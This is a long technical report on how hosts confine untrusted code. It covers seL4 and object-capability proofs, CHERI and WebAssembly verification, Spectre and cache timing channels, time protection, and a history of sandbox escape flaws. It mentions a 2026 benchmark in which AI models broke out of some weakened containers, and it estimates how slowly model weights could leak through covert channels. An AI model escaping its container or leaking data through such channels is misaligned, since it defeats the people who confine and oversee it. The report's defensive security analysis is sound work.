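The correctness proof originally had about 200,000 lines. All the proofs together now run to well over a million lines, according to Heiser's *seL4* (2026). They still cover only a kernel running on a single processor core. The proofs for a version with better control over processor time are due to be finished in 2027. The proof of secrecy now also covers 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*.

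The kernel's record is some evidence that the proofs prevent defects in the code they cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite continued use and frequent testing. Over the same period, it reports small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in this comparison.

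### How can trusted code keep its promises to a hostile guest?

The seL4 theorems treat each component as an opaque unit. Object-capability languages require a finer-grained analysis, because trusted objects and a guest may share one program and call each other constantly. A host needs to know that a trusted object will behave as specified, whatever code runs alongside it. Researchers call this property robust safety.

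Suppose the bookkeeper's firm numbers its summaries, and the host gives the guest a counter for this purpose. The number must never go down. In Hardened JavaScript, the counter could look like this:

```javascript
function makeCounter() {
  let n = 0;
  return harden({
    next() { n = n + 1; return n; }
  });
}
```

The promise is that for every guest and every pair of moments during the run, the later value of `n` is at least as large as the earlier one. A proof can proceed as follows:

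1. Only code written inside `makeCounter` can read or change `n`, because the language gives other code no way to reach it.
2. The only such code that runs after the counter exists is `next`, which adds one.
3. The guest receives an object that offers `next`, and calling it returns a number. The guest can't alter the object, because `harden` has frozen it.
4. Each step of the guest therefore either leaves `n` alone or calls `next`. Neither lowers `n`.

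The argument doesn't require inspecting the guest's code, but it does depend on every line of the counter. Suppose a programmer changes `next` so that it remembers the old number, passes it to a function supplied by the guest, and only then stores the old number plus one. If `n` is 5, the guest's function could use the counter three more times before returning, which would raise `n` to 8. The original call would then set `n` to 6, lowering the number even though the guest never touched `n` directly. Mistakes like this are easy to overlook, so researchers wanted proof methods that handle them reliably.

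An early result came from Sergio Maffeis, John Mitchell and Ankur Taly, whose 2010 paper *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications* studied web pages that combine programs from several untrusted sources. They proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja project is capability-safe, and that programs with no overlap in their authority cannot interfere with each other. This makes the rule that "only connectivity begets connectivity" a theorem for that subset. The theorem helps little with the counter, because the guest is connected to the counter and the counter is connected to `n`, so connections alone can't rule out that the guest lowers `n`.

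*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) addresses this problem by defining which values are safe to give to untrusted code while a promise is in force. Numbers are always safe, and a function is safe if calling it with safe values keeps the promise and returns a safe value. The paper proves, for a small core version of JavaScript, that code which starts with only safe values can never produce an unsafe one. A programmer using this result only has to show that `next` is safe. The altered version fails this test because a guest's function can run in the middle of it.

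In 2017, David Swasey, Deepak Garg and Derek Dreyer developed a logic for such proofs that also handles concurrent programs. Their paper, *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, includes proofs for Redell's forwarding object with a switch and for the membrane that extends it. The proof assistant Coq checked all of them. Programmers had relied on these patterns for decades and can now use each one without proving it again.

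All three results require the guest's language to follow the rules. Code compiled from C does not, which is why hosts put it in a sandbox. In *The High-Level Benefits of Low-Level Sandboxing* (2020), Michael Sammler and colleagues proved that a sandbox can give trusted code the same kind of guarantee, provided that the trusted code treats everything from the guest as a value of unknown type. If the invoice guest returns a total, for example, the host can't assume that it's a number. Sammler and colleagues also verified wrappers that check such values and convert them to more useful types.

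The languages in these proofs are simplified models. A real JavaScript engine has far more features and built-in functions, and a mistake in any of them could break the rules the counter depends on.

### Proofs about processors and WebAssembly

CHERI, which builds capabilities into the processor, moves some of those rules into hardware. Its central theorem is that, until control passes to another part of the system, no sequence of ordinary instructions can give a program more authority than it has through the capabilities it holds or could load from memory. *Verified security properties for the capability-enhanced CHERI-MIPS architecture* uses results of this kind to prove that a simple compartment stays isolated from the rest of the system. The proof covers an instruction-set specification complete enough to boot an operating system. In 2022, Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues proved the central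 theorem for Morello, Arm's prototype, from an official specification of 62,000 lines.

Programs also need to call each other across compartments, and they usually share a stack that holds their temporary data. Georges (2023) designed new kinds of capability that protect this data efficiently, with machine-checked proofs. All of this work covers the design of the instruction set, so a chip that fails to follow the design can still break the guarantee.

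For WebAssembly, researchers have verified different layers of the engine separately.

VeriWasm, from Evan Johnson and colleagues in 2021, checks the machine code compiled from one particular guest. It rejects the code unless it can establish that every memory access, jump and use of the stack stays within the sandbox. The compiler no longer has to be trusted for these properties, because VeriWasm would catch a missing bounds check. Johnson and colleagues proved the checking method sound and built the tool for Lucet, an engine since retired in favour of Wasmtime. The cloud company Fastly used VeriWasm.

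VeriWasm does not cover the host functions that a guest calls to open files or use the network. In 2023, Johnson and other colleagues covered this layer with WaVe, an engine component that provides WASI. They verified that its functions access only the guest's own memory and only the files and network connections that the host allows. The proof assumes that the operating system behaves as its specification describes.

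Alexa VanHattum and colleagues built Crocus, a tool that checks translation rules in Cranelift, the compiler inside Wasmtime. Cranelift contains many of these small rules. One might, for example, replace a multiplication by 8 with an instruction that shifts a number three binary places to the left. Crocus uses an automatic solver to check whether any input would make the two sides of a rule give different results. In a 2024 paper, they applied it to rules for whole-number operations on 64-bit Arm processors. Crocus reproduced three known bugs, one with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10, and found two new ones. It checks individual rules and leaves the rest of the compiler unverified.

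The proofs from these projects do not combine into a single theorem that extends from the guest's instructions to the processor, because the projects use different tools and cover different software.

### What the proofs have in common

All of these proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. Manufacturers publish lists of known faults in their processors, and Klein and colleagues found that one of their own development boards often produced interrupts that were impossible under their model. Attackers can also cause some hardware faults deliberately. The hardware model is also incomplete. According to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel yet accounts for the hardware that controls which memory a device can reach.

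The specification must also describe what people want. The counter is proved never to go down, but ordinary JavaScript numbers lose precision when they get very large. Once `n` reaches 9,007,199,254,740,992, adding one no longer changes it, so every later summary gets the same number even though the proved property still holds. At a million summaries a second, it would take about 285 years to reach this point, so the firm can ignore it. The two flaws in seL4's specification were harder for Klein and colleagues to ignore. Proving further properties of a specification makes such gaps less likely, but nobody can prove that it captures every expectation people have.

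The host also has to set the system up correctly. If a launcher gives the invoice guest the root of the disk, the confinement theorem still holds, but *W*(*C*) now includes the payroll. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns seL4's users that they do not get a verified kernel just by downloading it, or a verified system just by building on a verified kernel. To reduce the risk of setup errors, the seL4 team created a language for describing which components should hold which capabilities, and a program that sets up the system from that description. They proved that the program, as designed, either produces the described arrangement or halts. In 2014 they had not yet proved that its C code followed the design.

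Finally, the proof has to match the version in use. Even a trivial edit to the code can invalidate seL4's proofs, so its developers recheck all of them automatically after each change. Otherwise, people can keep relying on an outdated proof. For example, verification missed a flaw in Cranelift because the verified model was out of date.

The proof checker is a smaller worry, because it is a short program that many people have examined, and a mistake in it would matter only if it made the checker accept a false proof of the theorem in question. Combining verified parts is harder. Anjana Rajan notes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

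### What happens when proofs become cheap?

For most of this history, cost determined what people verified. Klein and colleagues put the cost of writing seL4 and proving it correct at $362 per line of code. They estimated that repeating the work on a similar kernel would take eight person-years, because the tools already existed. Larger systems remained impractical to verify. Heiser's rule of thumb is that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long needs about a hundred times the work.

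Better engineering has made some proofs reusable. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of seL4 rose from 13 to 90 percent in a year. Developers also added one platform without help from proof specialists.

AI systems now do some of the work of writing proofs. One system proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from the seL4 proofs, though people had already worked out which theorems to prove. Other researchers trained a model for the same kind of work that organizations can run on their own computers, avoiding the fees for large commercial models. In another project, AI agents helped verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proofs' model of the machine includes devices that access memory directly and several processor cores, both of which the seL4 proofs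 leave out. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

An AI system's unreliability matters less when it writes proofs than in most other work. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so the AI system has to try again. A host can therefore accept a proof from the same untrusted system that wrote the guest, as long as someone else chose the theorem.

The trusted code around a guest would benefit most. Launchers, file readers and device drivers are often short, and Heiser reports that automatic tools look capable of verifying seL4 components of fewer than 500 lines. An AI system can also repair a proof whenever a programmer edits the code, which makes it easier to keep proofs up to date. It could also prove things about the guest itself, such as that the invoice program never writes more than one file. That would give the bookkeeper a second line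 of defence if the sandbox had a flaw.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make the hardware more reliable or the launcher's grants better chosen, and a model without a clock still can't be used to prove a theorem about timing. Kleppmann expects that deciding what to prove will become the hard part. The bookkeeper might ask for a proof that the summary shows the correct total. An AI system could easily prove that the program adds its numbers correctly. To prove that those numbers are the right ones, somebody would first have to define mathematically what counts as the amount due on a scanned invoice.

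## What can still leak through timing and shared hardware?

The seL4 secrecy proof leaves out timing because its method does not model time, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out. A guest can obey every capability rule and still send or learn a secret through the time operations take.

Many of these leaks involve the cache, a small memory that holds copies of recently used data and is faster than main memory. Programs on the same processor share it, so when one program fills the cache, it displaces another program's data and slows that program's next reads. Suppose somebody wrote the invoice program to pass the firm's bank password to another program on the machine. The invoice program could fill the cache to signal a 1 and leave it alone to signal a 0, and the other program could work out each bit by timing its own reads. Each program accesses only its own memory, so no capability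 check fails. Branch predictors, which guess what a program will do next, and the connection to main memory can carry signals too.

Google engineers who worked on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, explain why this is more than a defect in particular chips. McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, distinguish the state that a program can see, such as the contents of its memory, from the complete state of the chip, which includes the cache. Let *R* be the function that takes a complete state to the visible one. Two complete states μ₁ and μ₂ can look identical to the program:

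*R*(μ₁) = *R*(μ₂).

A proof about visible states treats two machine states as the same if they differ only in their hidden state, μ₁ or μ₂. But if the program runs faster from μ₁ than from μ₂, anyone who can time it can tell the two apart. Chip designers add hidden state to make some runs faster, so nearly every such optimization is a possible leak.

### Learning a secret and sending one out

A guest can use shared hardware to learn a neighbour's secret or to leak a secret that the host gave it. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate threats.

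In the first case, the neighbour leaks data by accident. An encryption program might use the cache in a pattern that depends on its key, and a guest that observes the pattern can work out the key. This is a side channel, and it is the main worry for cloud companies. Their customers' programs can already communicate with the outside world, so the company cannot stop a program from sending out data it already has. It can only prevent the program from getting its neighbours' data.

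In the second case, the sender cooperates, which makes this covert channel faster and more reliable. Ge and colleagues measured such a channel in a version of seL4 that kept the two programs' own memory from interfering in the cache. Both programs still shared the kernel's code, so the sender could signal through its choice of system calls. The channel carried 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second.

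The invoice program could learn something about a payroll program on the same processor and hide it in the summary, or it could signal the invoices' contents to a neighbouring program that has a network connection. A defence against one may not stop the other.

### Why Spectre undermined isolation inside a process

Fast processors can guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early, discarding the results if the guess was wrong. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) describes this technique, called speculative execution. Designers had assumed that wrong guesses did not affect security because the processor restores the program's state afterward.

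When a processor discards the results of a wrong guess, it does not restore the cache. Suppose an engine checks that an address lies inside the guest's memory before each read. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and read a byte of the host's memory before the check finishes. When the check fails, the processor discards the byte, so the guest never receives it. But the byte's value may have affected what is now in the cache, and the guest may be able to detect that with a clock.

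Earlier side channels revealed only computations that a program actually performed, so programmers could concentrate on protecting encryption software and other programs that handle secrets. Spectre can also expose data sitting unused in memory. McIlroy and colleagues concluded that, in most languages with a clock and on most processors of the time, a program could pass all the language's checks and still read all the memory in its process. They built working examples in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly. The JavaScript version read more than 10 bytes per second using an imprecise clock.

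"Spectre Is Here to Stay", a 2019 paper, argues that speculative-execution flaws in processors "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality", with no known comprehensive remedy in software. Chrome's developers stopped relying on language-level protections to keep websites' data apart and put different sites in different processes.

This conclusion applies directly to object-capability languages and WebAssembly, since both can run programs that don't trust each other in one process. Some of their guarantees still hold. Speculative execution can reveal data but cannot change it, so a guest can't alter the payroll. In a memory-safe language, a guest also can't use another object's reference just by reading its bits, though it can use any password or access key it reads.

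### Separate processes

The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a guest that speculatively reads everything in its process finds only its own data and whatever the engine keeps there. The extra process adds little overhead for one invoice program.

Giving every customer a separate process would add much more overhead for Cloudflare, whose Workers service runs customers' programs close to the people who use them. Each machine has to host thousands of active customers and may switch between them thousands of times a second. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, separate processes could easily multiply processor use by ten.

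Running a guest in a separate process is only a partial defence. *Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) explains that a guest can influence predictors it shares with another process and cause the program there to leak its own secrets. A guest in a separate process can also deliberately signal through the cache.

### Compiler changes

A compiler can add instructions that make the processor wait for a check to finish. When McIlroy and colleagues added one to every branch, a standard set of JavaScript tests took 2.8 times as long. Forcing out-of-range list positions to zero, even during speculation, slowed the tests by 10 percent, and a broader version slowed them by 19 percent. Such protections are easy to lose, and one engineer accidentally removed some while making an unrelated improvement to the compiler. The team found no effective software defence against one type of Spectre,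 in which the processor reads an old value before a newer one has reached memory.

Swivel is a WebAssembly compiler that lets the processor keep executing code speculatively but limits the effects of a wrong prediction. It divides the guest's code into short blocks without internal jumps and forces every memory access in a block to stay inside the sandbox. Two of its four versions also place each guest at a random address, which makes leaks between guests harder but not impossible. The other two are meant to eliminate Spectre leaks entirely.

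| Version | Slowdown on standard tests |
|---|---|
| Random placement, any processor | At most 10.3% |
| Random placement, with newer Intel features | At most 6.1% |
| Full protection, any processor | 3.3% to 86.1%, average 47.3% |
| Full protection, with newer Intel features | 8.0% to 240.2%, average 96.3% |

Code that used waiting instructions took 1.8 to 7.3 times as long to run as unprotected code, so Swivel is a large improvement. But its full versions still slow code considerably, and the ones that use Intel's features address only leaks through the data cache. Disselkoen and colleagues also assume that the compiler is correct. Swivel is meant to protect neighbours and the host from a guest that uses Spectre, so it does not stop a guest from signalling data it is allowed to hold to the outside.

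### Removing clocks and threads

A guest can learn from timing only if it can measure time, so the host can defend against timing leaks by withholding the clock. Hardened JavaScript does this by default, and a WebAssembly host can leave the clock out of the guest's imports. The host also has to forbid threads that share memory, because a guest can use them to build its own clock.

Making the clock less precise isn't enough to prevent timing leaks, because McIlroy and colleagues showed that a program can enlarge a tiny timing difference until any clock can detect it. Adding random errors to the clock isn't enough either, because they average out over many measurements. Browsers can't simply remove clocks, since existing web pages depend on them.

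Ge and colleagues consider it infeasible to deny a program all access to real time "except in extremely constrained scenarios". The invoice program fits this exception because it needs no clock, threads or network connection. A guest that exchanges messages with an outside computer could use that computer's clock in place of a local one.

Removing the guest's clock makes it harder for the guest to learn secrets but does not stop it from sending them, because only the receiver has to measure time. The receiver may be an ordinary program with access to a clock.

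Deterministic execution extends this idea by making the guest's results depend only on its inputs. Any clock the guest gets shows virtual time, such as a count of the guest's own instructions, so a slow cache doesn't change what the guest sees. Determinator, a system from 2010, applied this approach to cloud computing. StopWatch, from 2013, runs three copies of a system and takes the median of their timings before revealing an event to the outside. Ge and colleagues describe StopWatch as effective but very slow.

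Determinism is easier to arrange for the invoice job. The host could supply the invoices at the start, run the program without a clock or threads, and release the summary exactly one minute later. If the program finished within the minute, variations in the hardware's speed would not affect the summary's contents or when it arrived. Another program on the machine could still detect how heavily the guest was using the processor.

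### Cloudflare tried to make leaks too slow to matter

*Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats* (2020) describes how Cloudflare combined several weaker defences because running a separate process for every customer was impractical. A customer's program can't use multiple threads, and the clock it can read doesn't advance while it is computing. Cloudflare moves programs that behave suspiciously into their own processes, separates less trusted customers from more trusted ones, and periodically rearranges memory.

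None of these measures closes the channel. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) acknowledges that no complete defence against Spectre is known, whether customers' programs run in one process or in separate virtual machines. Cloudflare reasons that a slower leak gives it more time to respond, for instance by moving the suspicious program or restarting the service. If the leak is slow enough, it is no longer worth an attacker's effort.

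How well this works depends on how slow the leak is. In 2021, the known method leaked 120 bits per hour. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, describes research from 2024 and early 2025 that tested the live service again, using only programs the researchers controlled. They read a neighbouring program's memory at up to 12 bits per second, 360 times the 2021 rate, with 99 percent accuracy. The component that identifies suspicious programs failed.

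Cloudflare has since blocked this method and found no sign that anybody had used it against customers in the previous three years. In September 2025 it began using a processor feature called memory protection keys, which blocks a program's ordinary reads of another customer's data in the same process. It also improved its detection of suspicious long-running programs. Schwarzl and Pedersen do not consider these changes a complete solution. Their result also shows a weakness in the original strategy, since nobody can know in advance how much faster the next method will be.

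### Time protection for seL4

An operating system normally prevents programs from using each other's memory. Ge and colleagues proposed that it also prevent them from affecting each other's timing, which they called time protection. Their design for seL4 either divides a piece of hardware between groups of programs or resets it before another group uses it.

The larger caches can be divided. The operating system hands out memory in fixed blocks called pages, and each page can occupy only a certain part of the cache, known as its colour. If *S* is the size of the cache, *P* the size of a page, and *w* the number of places in the cache where a given piece of data can go, then

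number of colours = *S* / (*w* × *P*).

The Arm test machine had a 1,024 KB cache with *w* = 16. With 4 KB pages, that gives 1,024 / (16 × 4) = 16 colours. The kernel could give eight colours to the invoice program and eight to everything else, so that neither could displace the other's data from the cache.

The smallest cache on the Intel test machine was 32 KB with *w* = 8, which gives 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour. The kernel cannot divide it, so it clears the cache whenever it switches between groups. Clearing takes longer if a program has changed more data, and this variation would be another leak, so the kernel always waits for the longest time clearing could take. Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel's code, which addresses the 395-bit channel described above.

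On the Intel machine, leakage through the smallest data cache fell from 4 bits per observation to 0.0006. The next cache still leaked 0.05 bits, down from 2.7, probably because the processor kept loading data in advance, a feature the kernel could not reset. Most test programs ran less than 2 percent slower with half the cache. With full protection, the largest slowdown was 5.5 percent, and one program on the Arm machine ran 2 percent faster because another program no longer displaced its data from the cache.

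Time protection adds little overhead, but confining a guest that is trying to send secrets means running only one group of programs at a time, even on a machine with several processor cores. Groups running at the same time could signal to each other through the shared connection to memory. Time protection also doesn't cover physical channels such as heat, sound and power consumption.

Most processors still lack some of the features that time protection needs, according to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026). Cheshire, a research platform that uses the open RISC-V design, now has them. One instruction resets all the hidden state in a processor core and waits for a fixed time, and the kernel can clear selected parts of the largest cache. *fence.t.s* (2024) reports that a similar instruction closed every channel tested on a faster RISC-V core.

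### Can anyone prove that time protection works?

A proof about timing might seem to need an exact model of the processor, which manufacturers don't publish. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, found a way around this. They don't predict the exact order in which the kernel uses memory. Instead, they calculate a set *T* of all the addresses it might touch while serving one group of programs. If *D* is the part of memory assigned to that group, they need to prove that

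*T* ⊆ *D*.

The argument then holds for every order of access within *T*. *T* can include addresses that the kernel never touches, as long as they lie in *D*.

Buckley and colleagues proved that any kernel that meets this condition and a few others provides time protection if the hardware behaves as they assume. They also found a flaw in the original design by Ge and colleagues, which tried to put the cache into a known state by loading certain kernel data during each switch. This doesn't work reliably unless the cache's exact rule for discarding data is known.

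Nobody has finished proving that seL4 meets the condition. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, September 2026) reported that the first approach had disrupted the existing seL4 proofs in more than 685 places, even after some repairs. The team changed its approach and is now working through the kernel's abstract specification, and will move on to the C code afterward.

This proof will cover only groups that cannot communicate at all. One-way communication is harder, because reading shared memory changes the cache, and the sender can detect that. Copying the data between separate areas closes this channel but adds roughly 19 to 34 percent overhead per page.

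### How much can a slow channel carry?

A channel that carries *r* bits per second for *t* seconds can leak at most *r* × *t* bits. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to leak. An AI model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 trillion bits and would take about 50,000 years.

The table compares four rates. Two come from the tests of Cloudflare's service, and the fastest is the channel through seL4's shared kernel code.

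| Secret | 120 bits per hour | 1 bit per second | 12 bits per second | 395 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 2.1 hours | 4.3 minutes | 21 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Page of text, 2,000 characters | 5.6 days | 4.4 hours | 22 minutes | 41 seconds |
| Model with 100 billion parameters | 1.5 million years | 51,000 years | 4,200 years | 130 years |

A host can therefore protect model weights without closing every channel, as long as the channels stay slow and no faster route exists. Keys are much harder to protect. After Ge and colleagues gave each group its own copy of the kernel, they still measured 0.0006 bits per observation on the Intel machine, which they classed as closed or negligible. At one observation every two milliseconds, that would be 0.3 bits per second, enough for an ideal receiver to collect a 256-bit key in about 14 minutes.

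Limiting the running time helps too. If the host stops the invoice program after ten seconds, a channel of one bit per second leaks at most ten bits per run. But a program that runs every day could send a whole key in 26 days if it could tell from the invoices' dates which part to send next. Even a single run could leak a very short secret, such as whether the firm is about to go bankrupt, which takes one bit.

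### Does every channel have to be closed?

Later evidence supports Lampson's doubt that anyone could find every channel in a system. Processors contain hidden state that outsiders can't inspect, and researchers keep finding new ways to leak information through it. Even a completed proof of time protection would depend on the hardware working as specified and wouldn't cover physical channels. Closing every channel is probably impossible on an ordinary computer running ordinary software.

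A guest that has no secrets, or no outside listener to send them to, can't leak any, but both conditions are stricter than they appear. With Spectre, a guest may be able to read everything in its process, and on some hardware more than that. A host that gives the guest only public data but keeps its own passwords in the same process therefore hasn't met the first condition.

Besides a network connection, the listener might be another program on the machine, one that runs later and finds traces in the cache, or even the person who receives the output. If the invoice program obtains a neighbour's key and hides it in the summary, the bookkeeper could pass the key on by emailing the summary to a supplier.

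The invoice job can still come close to meeting both conditions. The host could run it on a separate machine that holds only the invoices, with no network connection and no other guests, and reset the machine afterwards. The invoices remain confidential, but they could then leak only through the summary, which the bookkeeper can keep inside the firm, so nobody needs to list the processor's hidden channels.

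Many useful jobs cannot work this way. A program that answers customers' questions from their account records needs both confidential data and an outside connection. It could include one customer's data in a reply to another, so closing timing channels would do little to keep the records secret. Closing them matters most for a cloud service that can't give every guest its own machine, because a guest may be able to read its neighbours' keys without having permission to see them.

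## How often have sandboxes for untrusted code failed?

Timing channels leak information even when every check in a sandbox works as designed. A sandbox can also fail because a check is wrong or missing. Developers publish such flaws in security advisories, usually with a corrected version, and rate most of them from 0 to 10 on a severity scale called CVSS, where 9 or more is critical.

People have found flaws in every widely used kind of sandbox, and in 2026 they found them much faster than before. The public record is a better guide to how often people find flaws than to how often guests escape, because an advisory means only that a guest could have broken a limit, and attackers who succeed rarely announce it.

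### Twelve Wasmtime advisories in one day

The WebAssembly engine Wasmtime has an unusually detailed record of flaws because its developers publish the ones they find and often explain why earlier checks missed them. The record was fairly short until 2026. The Bytecode Alliance, which maintains the engine, announced 11 security releases between November 2022 and November 2025. The worst flaw it fixed in those years let a guest read and write outside its memory on x86-64, the processor design in most PCs and servers. CIRCL's *RUSTSEC-2023-0090 (CVE-2023-26489)* lists the flaw's severity as 9.9.

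On April 9, 2026, the Wasmtime project published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that developers from Mozilla, Akamai, F5 and the University of California San Diego had spent three weeks using language models to search the engine for flaws. They built AI agents that read the code for possible flaws and then tested whether each one was real. The search led to 11 of the advisories. The twelfth covered a minor flaw that a user had reported.

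Two of the 11 flaws were critical, seven were moderate and two were low.

| Component | Flaws | Most serious consequence | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, a newer compiler | 4 | Escape from the sandbox | 9.0 |
| Cranelift, the default compiler | 2 | Escape from the sandbox | 9.0 |
| Passing text between components | 3 | Access outside the guest's memory | 6.9 |
| Passing other values between components | 1 | Crash of the host | 5.6 |
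| Reusing memory for a new guest | 1 | Leak of another guest's data | 2.3 |

The critical flaw in Cranelift affected only ARM64 processors, which are common in phones and increasingly in servers. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Wasmtime package* says the critical Winch flaw affected ARM64 too, and that hosts use Winch only if they choose it. Cranelift on x86-64, historically the combination that most services use and developers examine most closely, had one moderate flaw but neither of the critical ones.

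Gaps in testing may explain part of this pattern. Wasmtime relies on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any break it. Google's free fuzzing service has no ARM64 machines, so neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on ARM64. The developers don't know whether such fuzzing would have caught the ARM64 flaws. Their fuzzing had also covered only valid text, and they are more confident that a test with invalid text could have exposed all three flaws in how text was passed.

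The search found less after its first week and nothing new after its second.

### The verified model was out of date

The critical Cranelift flaw was in the compiler's translation rules. Researchers had formally verified those rules, but the flaw was introduced later, in version 32, about a year before the search found it. Nobody had updated the mathematical model to include the change, so the proof still applied to the older rules.

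When the developers updated the model, the verifier reported the same flaw that the language models had found. The method could have prevented the flaw if someone had run it on the new code. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to run the verifier automatically whenever a programmer changes a rule, as the seL4 team already does with its proofs.

### October and December

On October 19, 2026, the Wasmtime project published advisories for two more critical flaws in Cranelift, both rated 9.9. Either could let a malicious guest escape the sandbox, according to The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). One affected every processor design in versions before 43, while the other affected every release line until the project fixed it, but only on ARM64. The maintainers had reported no attacks, and as of October 26 neither flaw was on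 the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

The ARM64 flaw was already present in April, and hosts that installed April's fixes remained exposed to it for another six months, even though the April search had focused on the two compilers and had stopped finding flaws. When a search stops finding flaws, it may have reached the limit of its method while serious ones remain.

The other flaw was critical and affected hosts that had stayed on older versions. It was already gone from version 43, released before the April advisories, but remained in version 36, which the project supports for two years and which a host might choose for stability. Hosts on version 24 got no fix because support for it had ended in August.

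Another critical advisory for Cranelift followed on December 4. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8, lists fixed versions for four release lines, and identifies the project's own notice as GHSA-wpp4-fx5c-2pjv. The score assumes a total loss of secrecy and integrity, but the entry's description of the impact is machine-generated, so the entry is weak evidence that a guest could have escaped the sandbox.

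### Failures outside the compiler

A guest can exceed its limits without a compiler flaw if one of WASI's own checks fails. On May 21, 2026, the Wasmtime project fixed a high-severity flaw in one of these checks. Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (2026) reports that the flaw let a guest bypass the host's restriction on writing to files. In July, the project disclosed a similar flaw that let a guest overwrite files it was only supposed to read.

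stack.watch, a website that compiles entries from the US National Vulnerability Database, lists a broader failure from October. On macOS and some Linux systems, a guest that could write to any one folder could read and change every file that the host could. The invoice program has exactly that kind of access, since it writes its summary to an output folder. On an affected machine, a malicious version could have read the payroll, even though the host had set up both handles correctly.

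Other flaws from October and November let guests bypass the host's rules on network addresses or run far longer than their fuel should have allowed.

More than half of the 42 recent Wasmtime flaws that stack.watch dates between October 2 and November 13 were less serious, because they only let a guest crash the host or exhaust its resources. The bookkeeper can run the job again after a crash, but on a cloud service that runs many customers' programs in one process, a crash can interrupt all of them.

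### A browser built to hold a malicious renderer

Object-capability languages have a much smaller record, partly because fewer people use them. An early test was the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that the company Combex wrote in the language E for DARPA, the US military's research agency. A browser's renderer turns a web page's code into the picture on the screen. Combex assumed that the renderer was malicious and tried to confine it so that it could draw the current page but not reach the user's files or contact other computers on its own.

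David Wagner and Dean Tribble found flaws in the DarpaBrowser that would have let a malicious renderer escape its sandbox (*A Security Analysis of the Combex DarpaBrowser Architecture*, 2002). Several came from the taming of the Java library, where approved functions gave access to more than their designers had realized. They considered the architecture promising and attributed the flaws mainly to its implementation.

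The review supports the rule that objects can affect only what they have references to, but it also shows that containment depends heavily on the objects the host supplies. Wagner and Tribble reviewed only one version of the browser, and each later addition to the library would need an equally careful review.

### What happened to JavaScript sandboxes

Google's Caja applied the object-capability approach to JavaScript, so that a web page could include programs from people its owner didn't trust. Google used it in several of its own products. In 2010, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly proved isolation for a subset of JavaScript based on Caja, but the full system still had to be updated as browsers changed.

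Google retired Caja in January 2021. It explained in its notice that nobody had kept Caja up to date with research on web security, and that Google engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities. Google's scripting service had already moved from Caja, which depended on one small team, to a sandbox that browsers provide. Browser makers have to maintain that sandbox for every website.

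The design company Figma changed course faster. In 2019 it began running plug-ins in the Realms shim, an open-source library that created separate environments within a single JavaScript engine. Researchers soon reported flaws that let a plug-in escape. Figma then switched to a small JavaScript engine compiled to WebAssembly, as an update to its article *How to build a plugin system on the web and also sleep well at night* (2019) explains. A plug-in that breaks out of this engine is still inside the WebAssembly sandbox.

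A third library, vm2, ran untrusted JavaScript on servers. Its maintainers discontinued it in July 2023 after a series of critical escapes and advised users to move to a different design. They later resumed work on it, and in January 2026 they disclosed another escape, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

All three libraries failed because they tried to separate guest code from host code inside an engine that wasn't designed for it. JavaScript has many built-in objects that connect to each other, and its designers add features every year. A library's developers have to find every connection, because an attacker can exploit any they miss.

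The record is less worrying for Hardened JavaScript, because it freezes the shared objects and uses features added in later versions of the language. However, it too must keep up with a changing language, and a short list of known flaws does not show that it has few.

### Containers and virtual machines

Containers and virtual machines have failed too. In January 2024, the developers of runc, the program that starts most containers, fixed a flaw rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity that gave a container access to the host's files. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed a flaw rated 9.3 in its VMware products that let an attacker who controlled a virtual machine run code on the host. Broadcom also reported signs that attackers had already used the flaw. In a March 2026 benchmark led by the UK's AI Security Institute, leading AI models were able to break out of some containers with known weaknesses.

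The VMware case is worse than anything publicly known about Wasmtime, because it apparently involved real attacks. That doesn't mean virtual machines are the weaker barrier, because attackers have more reason to look for flaws in VMware. Far more companies rely on it, and their machines hold data that attackers want.

### What does a rising count mean?

The table shows stack.watch's count of published flaws in the Bytecode Alliance's software, most of them in Wasmtime.

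| Year | Flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 2022 | 8 | 8.2 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2024 | 7 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 6 | 3.9 |
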